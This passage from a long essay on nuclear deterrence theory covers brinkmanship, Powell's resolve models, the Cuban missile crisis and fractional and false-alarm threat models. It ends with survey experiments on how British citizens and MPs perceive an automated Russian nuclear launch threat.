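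A side will also bear more risk when surrender is more painful. If the first side's payoff from yielding, q, falls from 0 to −10, its limit doubles to 18.2%. A government that wants its opponent to back down therefore has a practical reason to spare it humiliation. More destructive weapons lower the limit. With d at −1,000 and q back at 0, the first side will bear only 1%. The side with w = 30 will bear about 2.9%, so the contest continues at lower levels of risk.

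The formula depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is that every disaster is equally bad. Another is that leaders weigh a small chance of destruction by simple averages, although a leader might refuse any such gamble. Leaders must also know r, which nobody does in a real crisis. The most important assumption is that the opponent will give way if disaster doesn't come first. If there is only an even chance of that, and the side making the threat must otherwise yield after running the risk, its limit falls from 9.1% to 4.8%.

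A crisis is a series of gambles. At 1% a week, the cumulative risk passes 9.1% in the tenth week and 23.1% in the twenty-seventh. A side might decide at the start to hold out for only nine weeks. But once it has survived them, it only has to decide whether to accept another 1%. A government that always believes its opponent is a week from giving way could accept, one week at a time, a total risk that it would have refused at the beginning.

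### Who is more resolved?

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), the political scientist Robert Powell defined a state's "resolve" as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. This is close to what earlier theorists called the critical risk, r*. Powell had given both ideas a firmer basis in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), using a game where the players lack full information about each other.

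If both states know which of them is more resolved, there is no crisis. Suppose one can hold out for nine weeks and the other for twenty-six, and both know it. The first would lose after running nine weeks of risk, so it does better to yield at once, and better still not to start the dispute. Powell found that the states don't need to know each other's exact limits, only whose is higher.

Crises therefore happen when the balance of resolve is unclear. Each government thinks it probably cares more, so each takes another step, expecting the other to stop. Both may act rationally and still end up in a nuclear war.

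Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models brinkmanship in a crisis where neither state knows the other's resolve. Powell found that the more resolved state may lose, because it may wrongly believe that its opponent is even more resolved. More surprisingly, he also found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail.

The game of chicken illustrates how this could happen. Suppose each driver decides at random whether to swerve, with odds that leave the other driver indifferent between swerving and going straight. With the payoffs given earlier, the second driver must swerve 99.9% of the time to keep the first indifferent. If the first driver values winning at 10 instead of 1, a slightly lower chance of the second driver swerving is enough to make going straight worth the risk, and the figure drops to 99.0%. In this solution, then, a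 driver who cares more about winning faces an opponent who gives way less often. Real leaders don't choose by such calculations, but the example is a reason not to assume that a government can win by caring more.

Powell applied his later model to missile defence. A defence that stopped some incoming missiles would make disaster less terrible for the United States, which would raise its r*. If d improved from −100 to −50 in the first example, r* would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%. A hostile state with a few missiles would then be more likely to back down. But the United States would also press its interests harder. Powell concluded that unless the defence was extremely effective, the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States would probably rise, even if nobody overestimated the defence.

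Some critics think brinkmanship requires leaders who are eager to run risks. Richard Betts, a scholar of nuclear crises, called Schelling's strategy a "risk-maximizing approach". Powell replied that no state in his model raises the risk gladly. At each stage a leader can back down or accept a little more danger, and both choices are terrible.

### Who would launch?

Pauly and McDermott raise a more serious difficulty in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Ships may collide or a missile may go off by mistake, but unless someone has built a doomsday machine, a nuclear war doesn't begin until a leader decides to respond with nuclear weapons. Pauly and McDermott therefore add ledges to Schelling's cliff. A climber who slips lands a little further down, perhaps injured, and can decide whether to climb back up or jump. If it was irrational for a leader to start a nuclear war before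 an accident, the accident doesn't make it rational.

Their answer is that leaders keep the choice but nobody can predict how they will use it. Fear, anger and humiliation may lead someone to do what a calculation of costs and benefits would rule out. They distinguish three ways in which a crisis can get out of hand:

| Source of risk | Example | Who still has a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A warning shot hits a ship | The leaders, who decide how to respond |
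| Loss of self-control | A leader panics or believes a false alarm | The leader, whose judgement is impaired or mistaken |
| Loss of control over others | An officer uses authority that a leader delegated in advance | The officer, and then the enemy's leaders |

They say that Schelling discounted human beings and thought that brinkmanship required leaders to lose the choice. I think this goes too far. His own list of causes includes panic and madness, and much of chapter 8 is about how governments reach decisions. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling made the point as bluntly as they do: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." But he said much less about why a leader at the brink would choose war.

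A partial explanation in that article is that the leader may be afraid to wait. If whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Schelling found it hard to imagine an accident leading to full-scale war without this pressure. He recommended forces that could survive a surprise attack, so that leaders would have time to check whether an alarm was real.

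Brinkmanship is supposed to make threats believable between states that can each retaliate securely. But the more securely each side can retaliate, the less it needs to hurry, and the less likely an accident is to end in war. Powell argued in a 1985 article, which Pauly and McDermott quote, that the final step to nuclear war would be an irrational act, and that if such an act is implausible, there is no chance of war for the threat to rely on.

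They reply that such acts aren't implausible enough to dismiss. This seems right to me, since with d at −100 and w at 10, a 10% chance that a humiliated leader will lash out is enough to make the other side yield. But a government can't adjust its opponent's temper as it can adjust the number of bombers on alert, so it can't measure or control an emotional threat very well.

Psychology can also weaken the threat. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. A leader who is sure he controls a crisis won't feel much pressure from the risk of losing control, and he may take more risk than he should. McDermott (2026) adds that newer weapons, including AI and hypersonic missiles, increase the danger of misperception and leave leaders less time.

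Leaders' control over escalation also varies from one crisis to another. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald sort crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship is only one of their four types, and it fits crises in which leaders have little to gain from striking first but can't be sure of stopping the escalation. When leaders can control escalation, there is little risk of it getting out of hand for either side to exploit.

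### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship. American spy planes had found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy wanted the missiles removed, so this was a case of compellence. He ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from reaching the island.

The blockade couldn't remove the missiles that were already in Cuba. Pauly and McDermott summarise the usual account, in which it pressured the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by raising the chance that somebody would open fire. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with brinkmanship on both sides.

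Events did begin to slip out of control. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. The same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as was standard during an alert. The United States had also hurriedly set up south-facing warning radars that were prone to false alarms. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

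Each of these incidents left people with a choice, as Pauly and McDermott would expect. Kennedy's advisers had planned to attack an anti-aircraft site in Cuba if it shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back when one was shot down. His restraint is consistent with Schelling's account, which requires only that leaders feared what the next incident might lead to. There is good evidence that they did. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, found that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of it and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

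Some of the danger could not have influenced Kennedy, because he didn't know about it. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and by some accounts one captain nearly fired his while American ships were trying to force him to the surface. Washington learned of the torpedoes only decades later. But Khrushchev knew they were aboard, so they may have given him another reason to end the crisis.

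It's harder to show that Kennedy won because he ran the greater risk. The United States had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean and was preparing to invade Cuba, which was an ordinary, believable threat. It also had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, so Khrushchev had reason to expect a worse outcome from a war. Kennedy also publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. These concessions raised Khrushchev's q in the formula, so a smaller risk would be enough to make him yield.

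Kennedy's private concession suggests that the danger influenced him too. A shared risk gives both sides a reason to settle, and the side that created it may not get the better terms. I think Cuba is strong evidence that leaders change course because they fear losing control, but much weaker evidence that a government can use that fear to get what it wants.

### Do nuclear threats compel anyone?

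Cuba may also be exceptional. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear weapons are much use for coercion. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 and found that those made by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. They argue that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the punishment without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to capturing territory, and a state that used them would face severe consequences.

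A defender of Schelling can answer that his method doesn't rely on a threat to use nuclear weapons deliberately. But if the method worked well, nuclear states should have a visible advantage, since they can create a risk that other states can't, and Sechser and Fuhrmann didn't find one.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a more favourable result in an article published the same year. He looked only at crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He argues that this side has less to lose in a nuclear war and will therefore run more risk. The two findings are compatible, because a threat against a country without nuclear weapons can fail for reasons unrelated to the balance between two arsenals. Kroenig's result also suggests that the size of the arsenals still matters in a nuclear crisis, so a state may not be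 able to win by nerve alone.

Powell's work points to a problem with all such counts. If states stay out of disputes they know they would lose, nuclear risk may have its greatest effect where nobody makes a threat and no crisis occurs. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this selection, and their result held. But they could count only the threats that governments made, and a government that expects its neighbour to give way may never need to make one.

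## Automatic does not mean certain

Automatic retaliation can also leave something to chance, although it is easy to picture the first as a machine that is sure to respond and the second as leaders who might stumble into war. Whether a response is automatic depends on who or what controls the last step. Its certainty is a separate matter, measured by π, the chance that the response follows a crossing of the red line. π may be 1 or 0.01 whether the last step belongs to a machine that nobody can stop or to a president.

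| What controls the last step | Response almost certain | Response uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism | Kahn's doomsday machine, if it works | Schelling's box with a roulette wheel |
| A person | A government's reply to an all-out nuclear attack | A small war that leaders may fail to keep small |

Some automatic and nearly certain responses are part of ordinary trade policy. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports.

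A person's response can also be almost certain if that person has strong reasons to respond. During the Cold War there were serious proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons in Europe. Slantchev explains the argument that Germans could commit themselves to using the weapons against an invading Soviet army much more believably than Americans could. A German officer would still have had a choice, but Soviet leaders would have had less reason to hope that he would decline. Slantchev therefore distinguishes two ways for a leader to give up a decision: delegation, which gives it to someone else, and automatic fulfilment, which leaves it to no one.

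Leaders sometimes call a response automatic when they would have to order it themselves. According to the Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop cold war turning very hot*, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues at the table repeated "automatically", and Harriman went home alarmed. But the Soviet Union did not bring Dead Hand into service until 1985, so Khrushchev was almost certainly describing a decision that he and his colleagues would have to make.

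A real machine can also be far from certain to retaliate. If a doomsday machine's sensors miss four attacks in ten, its π is 0.6, even if no one can interfere with it. Its owner would presumably regard that as a defect, whereas Schelling described a machine whose owner would want the uncertainty.

### The box with a roulette wheel

Schelling imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would unquestionably start a total war if it went off. The owner sets the box down and tells the Soviet Union that the wheel will spin once a day, and that each spin has a known chance of starting the war. The box will keep running until the Soviet Union meets the owner's demands, and the owner can do nothing to stop it.

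The owner never has to claim that he would choose war, because the box controls the last step. On any given day, though, the box will probably do nothing. As with rocking the boat, the daily chance of war has to be low so that the Soviet Union has time to comply.

Schelling added in a footnote that this tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is. Although a person can stop a process that is going wrong, he reasoned that an opponent facing an automatic mechanism has less incentive to test the owner's resolve, and such a test prolongs the danger for both sides.

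As an invented example, suppose the wheel carries a 1% risk each week, and the opponent needs two weeks to withdraw its troops. If the owner has to turn the wheel by hand, the opponent may hold out, hoping the owner will give up. Ten weeks of this would expose both sides to a total risk of 9.6%. If nobody can stop the wheel, holding out achieves nothing, so an opponent that is ever going to comply should do so at once. The total risk over the two-week withdrawal is then 2.0%.

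The advantage disappears if the opponent can't comply, perhaps because it never understood the demand or because its own troops won't obey an order to withdraw. An automatic wheel, which can't be stopped, would then turn until it started the war, whereas the owner of a hand-turned wheel could give up after ten weeks. With these numbers, the automatic wheel is safer only if the chance of facing an opponent that can't comply is below about 8%.

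Another difficulty is that the box has to stop when the opponent complies. If the owner judges compliance, he can stop the box at any time by declaring himself satisfied, so the opponent can test his resolve again. If the box stops automatically, somebody has to write down in advance exactly what counts as compliance. The economist Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, warns that no finite description can fully capture what a threatener wants. An opponent may find an unexpected way to meet the written terms that is just as harmful as the behaviour they were meant to prevent. Myerson recommends stating general principles and relying on sympathetic observers to interpret them, but observers who could stop the box would also reintroduce human choice.

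So a real box would probably be less automatic than Schelling's imaginary one, but a threatener might still gain something from it. Schelling noted that a government that can't start a risk irreversibly may still have to win a war of nerves, but that this is better than being in a position where it loses if neither side acts.

### How likely should the response be?

Unlike the box, an ordinary deterrent threat harms nobody until the opponent crosses the red line, which might favor threatening certain ruin. Schelling's main reason for threatening less is that threats sometimes fail.

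In the game of the red line, the threat works only if

π > 1/(1 + X),

where X measures how badly retaliation would hurt the challenger. Schelling let P stand for the chance that the challenger crosses anyway. The threatener may have misjudged what the challenger wants, for example, or the challenger may already have committed itself to crossing. He assumed for the moment that P does not depend on π.

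The challenger then complies with probability 1 − P, which gives the threatener 1. If it crosses and no response follows, the threatener gets 0. With probability Pπ, the challenger crosses and the response does follow, which costs the threatener Y. The threat is therefore worth

1 − P − PπY

to the threatener. Once π is high enough for the threat to work, raising it further does not make the challenger any more likely to comply. It only makes failure more expensive, so the threatener should choose the lowest π that still works.

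If X is 4, Y is 9 and P is 0.2, the lowest workable π is just above 0.2. Certain retaliation is worth 1 − 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.0 to the threatener, which is worse than the 0 from making no threat. With π just above 0.2, the threat is worth about 1 − 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.44. The challenger is equally likely to comply in both cases, so all of the difference comes from the one time in five that the threat fails.

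The lower π also makes the threat worth using against less reliable opponents. With the same X and Y, a threat of certain retaliation is worth making only if P is below 10%, but a threat with π just above 0.2 is worth making as long as P is below about 36%.

Schelling called this a fractional threat, and he showed that π can also stand for the size of the punishment. If the threatener can fine both players up to some maximum, a 20% chance of the maximum fine has the same effect in the model as a guaranteed fine of one fifth the amount. A threatener that can impose small punishments therefore doesn't need a lottery. Randomness is useful when the only available punishment is too large and can't be divided, as with total war, because a government can create something like a one-in-five chance of it.

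Dixit and colleagues explain that the threatener has to give up control over whether the disaster happens while keeping control over how probable it is. They call this "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". It is hard to do in practice. Schelling's roulette wheel fixes the odds exactly, but a government that sends troops up a blocked road can only guess at them.

### When certainty is still better

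Schelling admitted that his assumption about P was rather special. It is like assuming that every burglar either steals for money and responds to the risk of arrest exactly as the model predicts, or steals for fun and ignores any threat. If burglars vary more gradually, a higher chance of arrest will deter more of them. A threatener that doesn't know its opponent's X may therefore lower P by raising π.

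But P has to fall a long way before a threat of certain retaliation is better than a risky one. Suppose again that Y is 9 and that a threat with π = 0.2 fails 20% of the time. A threat of certain retaliation is better only if it fails less than 5.6% of the time. If it fails 5% of the time, it is worth 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the threat with π = 0.2.

The requirement is harder to meet when the punishment is larger, so certainty is hardest to justify for threats of ruinous punishment, such as the one Kahn's machine would make. If Y is 1, the certain threat is better as long as it fails less than 12% of the time. If X and Y are both 100, the lowest workable π is about 1%. If a threat at that level fails 20% of the time, a certain threat is better only if it fails less than 0.4% of the time.

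Another advantage of certain retaliation in smaller disputes is that other people can check whether the government follows through. If a government promises to retaliate every time and then lets a crossing pass, everyone can see that it was bluffing. If it promises a 20% chance of retaliation, four crossings in five should pass without a response anyway, so observers can't easily tell whether the threat is real or the government has secretly disabled it. A government that expects many modest disputes and wants a reputation for keeping its word has good reason to respond every time.

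Myerson argues more generally that any given threat deters most strongly when opponents are sure that punishment will follow a provocation and won't follow good behaviour. This is compatible with Schelling's result, because Schelling's threatener wants enough deterrence at the lowest expected loss, rather than the strongest possible deterrence. But the formula 1 − P − PπY leaves out punishment that follows good behaviour.

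### False alarms

Schelling dealt with part of this problem through the example of a watchdog. A dog that readily bites trespassers probably also bites some people who are only walking past. If π is the chance that it bites a trespasser, he wrote the chance of an inadvertent bite as aπ, where a is a fixed proportion. Leaving P aside, the threat is then worth

1 − aπ − aπY

to the dog's owner.

Raising π now makes the owner worse off even if every challenger complies. With X at 4, Y at 9 and a at 0.1, a dog that is certain to bite trespassers is worth 0 to its owner, because it also has a one-in-ten chance of biting an innocent person, which would do the owner great harm. A dog with π just above 0.2 is worth about 0.8, but if a is 0.5 or more, no dog is worth keeping.

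Schelling left the lowest workable π unchanged. That is correct if the accident happens before the opponent can choose, as when a gun goes off before a burglar can raise his hands. The burglar runs that risk whatever he decides, so it doesn't affect his decision. But some dangers continue after the opponent has complied, and these reduce what he gains by complying. For example, people who expect the dog to bite them even on the pavement have less reason to stay out of the garden.

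The following extension of Schelling's model is this text's own. Let f, the false-alarm probability, be the chance that the response occurs although the challenger has complied. Complying is then worth −fX to the challenger instead of 0. Crossing is worth (1 − π) − πX, as before. The challenger complies only if

−fX > (1 − π) − πX,

which is the same as

π − f > (1 − π)/X.

The left side is the extra danger the challenger brings on itself by crossing. If X is 4 and π is 0.3, the right side is 0.175, so f must be below 0.125 to deter the challenger. If f is 0.15, the challenger crosses, although retaliation is just as likely to follow a crossing as it is when f is lower.

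If f equals π and both are below 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is positive. The threat then deters nothing, however large X is. The challenger faces the same danger whether it crosses or not, so it may as well take the territory. Myerson reaches the same conclusion without this game, writing that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance without one.

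Myerson concludes that a state needs credible restraint as well as credible resolve. Even an opponent that complies may fear a deliberate attack as well as an accidental one, and too much talk about being ready to fight can increase that fear. He expects weak states to have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and powerful states of their restraint.

A threatener's move can still deter even if it doesn't depend on what the challenger does, as long as it can't hurt a challenger that complies. Schelling analysed a threatener that commits itself to a 50–50 chance of a harsh move whatever the challenger does, where the move hurts the challenger only if the challenger has crossed. Mines buried under a disputed strip of land, for example, are there whether or not anyone comes, but they don't injure people who stay away.

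For threats such as general war, which would destroy a compliant opponent too, false alarms harm the threatener in two ways. They can cause the disaster although the challenger has complied, and they raise the lowest workable π to (1 + fX)/(1 + X), because the threatener has to restore the difference between crossing and complying. If the threatener chooses that lowest value, with X = 4, Y = 9 and P = 0.2 as before, the results are:

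| False-alarm probability (f) | Lowest workable π | Value of the threat to the threatener |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.208 | 0.35 |
| 3% | 0.224 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| 10% | 0.28 | −0.50 |

The threat stops being worthwhile when f reaches about 4.7%. Above that level, the threatener could still deter the challenger by raising π, but it would do better to make no threat.

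*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes false alarms from two other mistakes a warning system can make: detection failures, in which the defender misses a real attack, and misidentifications, in which it blames the wrong attacker. Detection failures lower π. Misidentifications lower π for the real attacker and raise f for the state blamed.

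Reducing one kind of error often increases another. Slantchev observes that a warning system sensitive enough to react whenever it should will sometimes also react to innocent events, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Suppose a machine always retaliates when its detector registers a crossing, whichever of two settings the detector is on. The sensitive setting registers 90% of crossings and has a 15% chance of a false alarm. The strict setting registers only 30% of crossings but has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Either setting would deter a challenger whose X is 4. With Y at 9 and P at 0.2, the threatener's payoff is −2.02 on the sensitive setting and 0.18 on the strict one, so the threatener is better off with the strict setting even though it misses most crossings.

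The United States faced the same choice with its bombers. Slantchev describes how Strategic Air Command kept many of them in the air during the tensest years of the Cold War, ready to head for targets mostly in the Soviet Union. If the crews had been ordered to attack unless recalled, a radio failure could have started a war after the two governments had settled the crisis. Under the "fail-safe" procedure, the crews flew to points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This reduced the danger of an accidental war, but an enemy who jammed the radio could stop those bombers from retaliating.

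A government therefore shouldn't automate its response to every warning. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender deters better if it can commit to a strategy in advance, but that committing to retaliate more after every signal is not always best. Retaliation after a doubtful signal may hit an innocent state, which gives that state less reason to behave well.

### How a small risk accumulates

The probabilities π and f cover a whole dispute, but a device such as Schelling's box creates a risk every day or every week. If the weekly risk is r and stays the same, the chance of disaster within n weeks is

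1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

A 1% weekly risk of disaster adds up to 9.6% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year. By the end of the sixty-ninth week, disaster is more likely than not to have happened. The threatener would have to hold the weekly risk to about 0.2% to keep the risk over a year below 10%.

A threatener who creates only a low weekly risk may also need a long time to persuade anyone. With X at 4, the challenger will accept any total risk below 20%. At 1% a week, if it expects the threatener to give up after twenty weeks, it faces a total risk of 18.2% and will hold out. If it expects the contest to last twenty-three weeks, the total risk is 20.6% and it will comply. A government that is visibly losing patience therefore can't rely on a small weekly risk, because its opponent can hope to outlast the government. The unstoppable box avoids this problem because nobody can outlast it.

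A deterrent that can go off by mistake is dangerous even in the years when no one crosses the line, whereas the danger that follows a crossing lasts only as long as the opponent's defiance. A system with a 1% chance of a disastrous false alarm each year has a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years, even though it may seem safe to the officials who inspect it.

These calculations assume that the weekly risk stays the same and that one week's result doesn't affect the next. In a real crisis, exhausted crews might make more mistakes as time went on, or a near miss might frighten both governments into taking more care. Either way, a small weekly risk can still add up to a very large one by the time the dispute ends.

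### What makes a risk usable

A government that wants to influence an opponent by creating a shared risk has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The risk is contingent on whether the opponent crosses the red line.
2. Both sides recognise it.
3. The threatener can bear it for as long as the dispute may last.
4. Compliance ends it in time to prevent the disaster.

The second condition applies to the threatener as well as the opponent. A danger that only the opponent has noticed may still influence its decisions, but the threatening government can't decide whether a risk is worth running if it doesn't know about it.

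One of Schelling's examples meets all four conditions. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on the driver. The driver accelerates until a fatal crash is a real possibility and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. Both men can feel how fast they are going, the driver can choose a speed he is willing to bear for a minute, and he can brake once the gun is gone. Schelling pointed out that this works only if some speeds are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. If the car were completely safe below sixty miles an hour and sure to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

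A hair-trigger alert, which keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, is harder to use in this way. The risk depends on the opponent's behavior if a government orders the alert only when the opponent crosses the red line and cancels it when the opponent withdraws. A permanent alert keeps the danger of a false alarm high even when the opponent complies, so it does much less to reward compliance.

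The opponent may also misread the alert. It can see bombers dispersing but can't tell how likely a false alarm is, and it may strike first because it thinks an attack is coming. If it puts its own forces on alert instead, the total risk may become much larger than the threatener intended to bear. Dixit and colleagues argue that in the Cuban missile crisis both sides lost control over the risk. It can also be hard to end the danger quickly, because neither side wants to stand down first. A short alert during a crisis might satisfy the four conditions, but a permanent one would not.

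Authority delegated to local commanders is more clearly conditional if they may use their weapons only against an invasion, but it is much harder for the opponent to recognise. During the Cuban crisis, according to Dixit and colleagues, the Soviet leadership twice prepared orders that would have allowed General Issa Pliyev, its commander in Cuba, to use short-range nuclear weapons if the United States invaded, but cancelled both before sending them. Pliyev's instructions were to use every means except nuclear weapons. If Moscow had sent the orders secretly, an invasion would have become more dangerous without American leaders knowing why. American surveillance discovered the short-range weapons on 26 October, but aerial photographs couldn't show who had permission to fire them.

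A public announcement might have solved this, although Slantchev warns that opponents may not believe that a leader has really delegated a decision. Moscow would also have needed a way to withdraw Pliyev's authority once the United States complied, and a commander under attack might not receive the message. But if Moscow could reliably withdraw that authority, American leaders could have hoped that it would do so as soon as the invasion began. Delegation can therefore create a usable risk, but only if leaders convince the opponent that they will withdraw the authority if it complies and not if it crosses the line.

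A bomb that explodes at random, whatever anyone does, fails as a threat even if both governments know the exact odds and can bear the risk. The opponent faces the same risk whether or not it complies (f equals π), so complying makes it no safer. It may even attack the country that holds the bomb if it thinks it can destroy the bomb before it explodes. Schelling's box could contain the same roulette wheel and carry the same daily risk, but it stops when the opponent complies. Without that connection, the box's owner would run the full risk of war and gain no influence.

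## What people believe about automated nuclear threats

In the game of the red line, π and f stand for what the opponent believes, but algebra can't show what people would believe about a nuclear threat that a computer carries out. History provides little evidence either, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and no government has yet gone through a crisis with a launch system that its opponents knew to be automatic. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz therefore presented an imaginary crisis to two samples of the British public and to a group of members of Parliament (MPs). In some versions Vladimir Putin controlled a nuclear threat, and in others a computer controlled the same threat.

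### The crisis in Estonia

The scenario is the Russian invasion of Estonia described earlier. It takes place in 2030, when the war in Ukraine has been over for five years and Putin still leads Russia. He announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

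Putin would make the final decision in the human version, while a computer connected to Russia's early-warning systems would make it in the automated version. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order. Only the automated version mentions that the launch system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz then asked for the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft, which is the respondent's estimate of π. They also asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the red line, which corresponds to f. To test whether the threat worked, they asked how strongly respondents would support or oppose Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

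The scenario is somewhat plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a *New York Times* report that American intelligence agencies once put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

### Two surveys of the public

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the human version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20%, compared with 10.9% in the human group). But 42% of them still supported crossing it, compared with 47% in the human group. Since strong opposition rose by more than support fell, some of the increase must have come from people who would otherwise have been neutral or mildly opposed.

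Respondents thought an automated system was more likely than Putin to carry out the threat. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the wording had made the contrast too strong, since a real system might well include an override. In February 2024 they repeated the survey with about 1,060 people, without the sentences about who would make the final decision. Respondents again thought that automation made both deliberate and accidental nuclear use more likely. The effect on their willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

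The milder wording doesn't seem to have weakened the effect on belief. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later essay by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), puts the public's increase at over 13 points and mentions a sample of more than 1,000, which suggests that the figure comes from the second survey.

The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make Russia seem more menacing, increase support for military spending and reduce support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. The first survey showed no significant difference on any of these. Their explanation is that people who have just read that Putin may launch a nuclear weapon at Britain are already alarmed, so automating the threat can add little.

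*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, supports this. Every respondent in its first survey read a vaguer threat before either of the explicit threats. In it, Putin warned NATO not to attack his troops and said that Russian radar could detect an attack, but he didn't mention nuclear weapons. After reading this warning, 35% of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked. After reading one of the explicit threats, 56% did, and support for attacking fell from 54% to 45%. The explicit threats also made respondents see Russia as more threatening, and made them more willing to spend heavily on defence and less willing to disarm.

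Making an open nuclear threat hurts a leader, but automating the threat doesn't appear to add to the harm. That would make automation more tempting for a leader who has already decided to threaten openly. But a questionnaire measures only first reactions, and a country that had lived under an automated threat for a year might well rearm faster.

### Members of Parliament

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 MPs through the polling company YouGov, using the milder wording. Splitting such a small group in two would have reduced precision, so each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

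| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses | Perceived chance of accidental use | Willingness to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | More than 13 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |

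The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten people. Yet they thought nuclear use was barely more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz report average estimates of 38.5% for the human threat and 39.1% for the automated one. The average estimates for an accidental launch were 26.3% with the human threat and 28.2% with the automated one.

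An estimate of 39% is surprisingly low for the automated threat. The MPs had just read that the response would be completely automated and that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Anyone who took this literally should have put the chance of a launch close to 100%, allowing a little for malfunction. Perhaps the MPs suspected an override, which the milder wording left open, or thought Putin would turn the system off as NATO's aircraft took off.

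How much automation appears to matter also depends on how one measures willingness. On a seven-point scale where a higher score means more readiness to back down, the MPs averaged 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the human threat and 3.0 after the automated one. By this measure, making the threat explicit mattered about twice as much as automating it. But automation mattered more when measured by the share of MPs who supported crossing. That share fell by 13.3 points between the vague warning and the automated threat, and automation accounts for about nine of those points. On both measures, the effect of automation is fairly unlikely to be due to chance, but with 117 people, a small number of different answers could erase it.

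MPs' responses are better evidence than the public's of how a government would react, although in a real crisis the prime minister and a few colleagues would decide. Public opinion also matters, because leaders worry about voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites and the public usually respond to experimental treatments in the same way. However, these MPs and members of the public responded differently on the credibility of an automated threat.

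### What were they afraid of?

Schwartz and Horowitz theorize that automation makes people think nuclear use is more likely, and that this belief makes them back down. Both changes were clear only in the first survey. In the second, only people's beliefs clearly changed, and among the MPs, only their willingness to fight did.

Even in the first survey, belief seems to explain only part of the result, so another motive may also matter. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the perceived chance of nuclear use accounts for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. That estimate is rough, because they could assign the threats at random but not the beliefs. Someone who wanted to stay out of Estonia anyway might report a high chance of nuclear war to justify that choice.

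Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the side making the threat, as in brinkmanship. But they describe an accidental launch as one that happens even though NATO has not crossed the line, so the risk doesn't depend on NATO crossing it.

The survey figures can be set against the condition derived earlier, in which a challenger complies only if

π − f > (1 − π)/X.

Schwartz and Horowitz don't make this comparison, so what follows is an interpretation of their results. It assumes that respondents estimated both risks with the same period and a similar attack in mind. If they were thinking of one week for π and several years for f, subtracting one from the other would make little sense.

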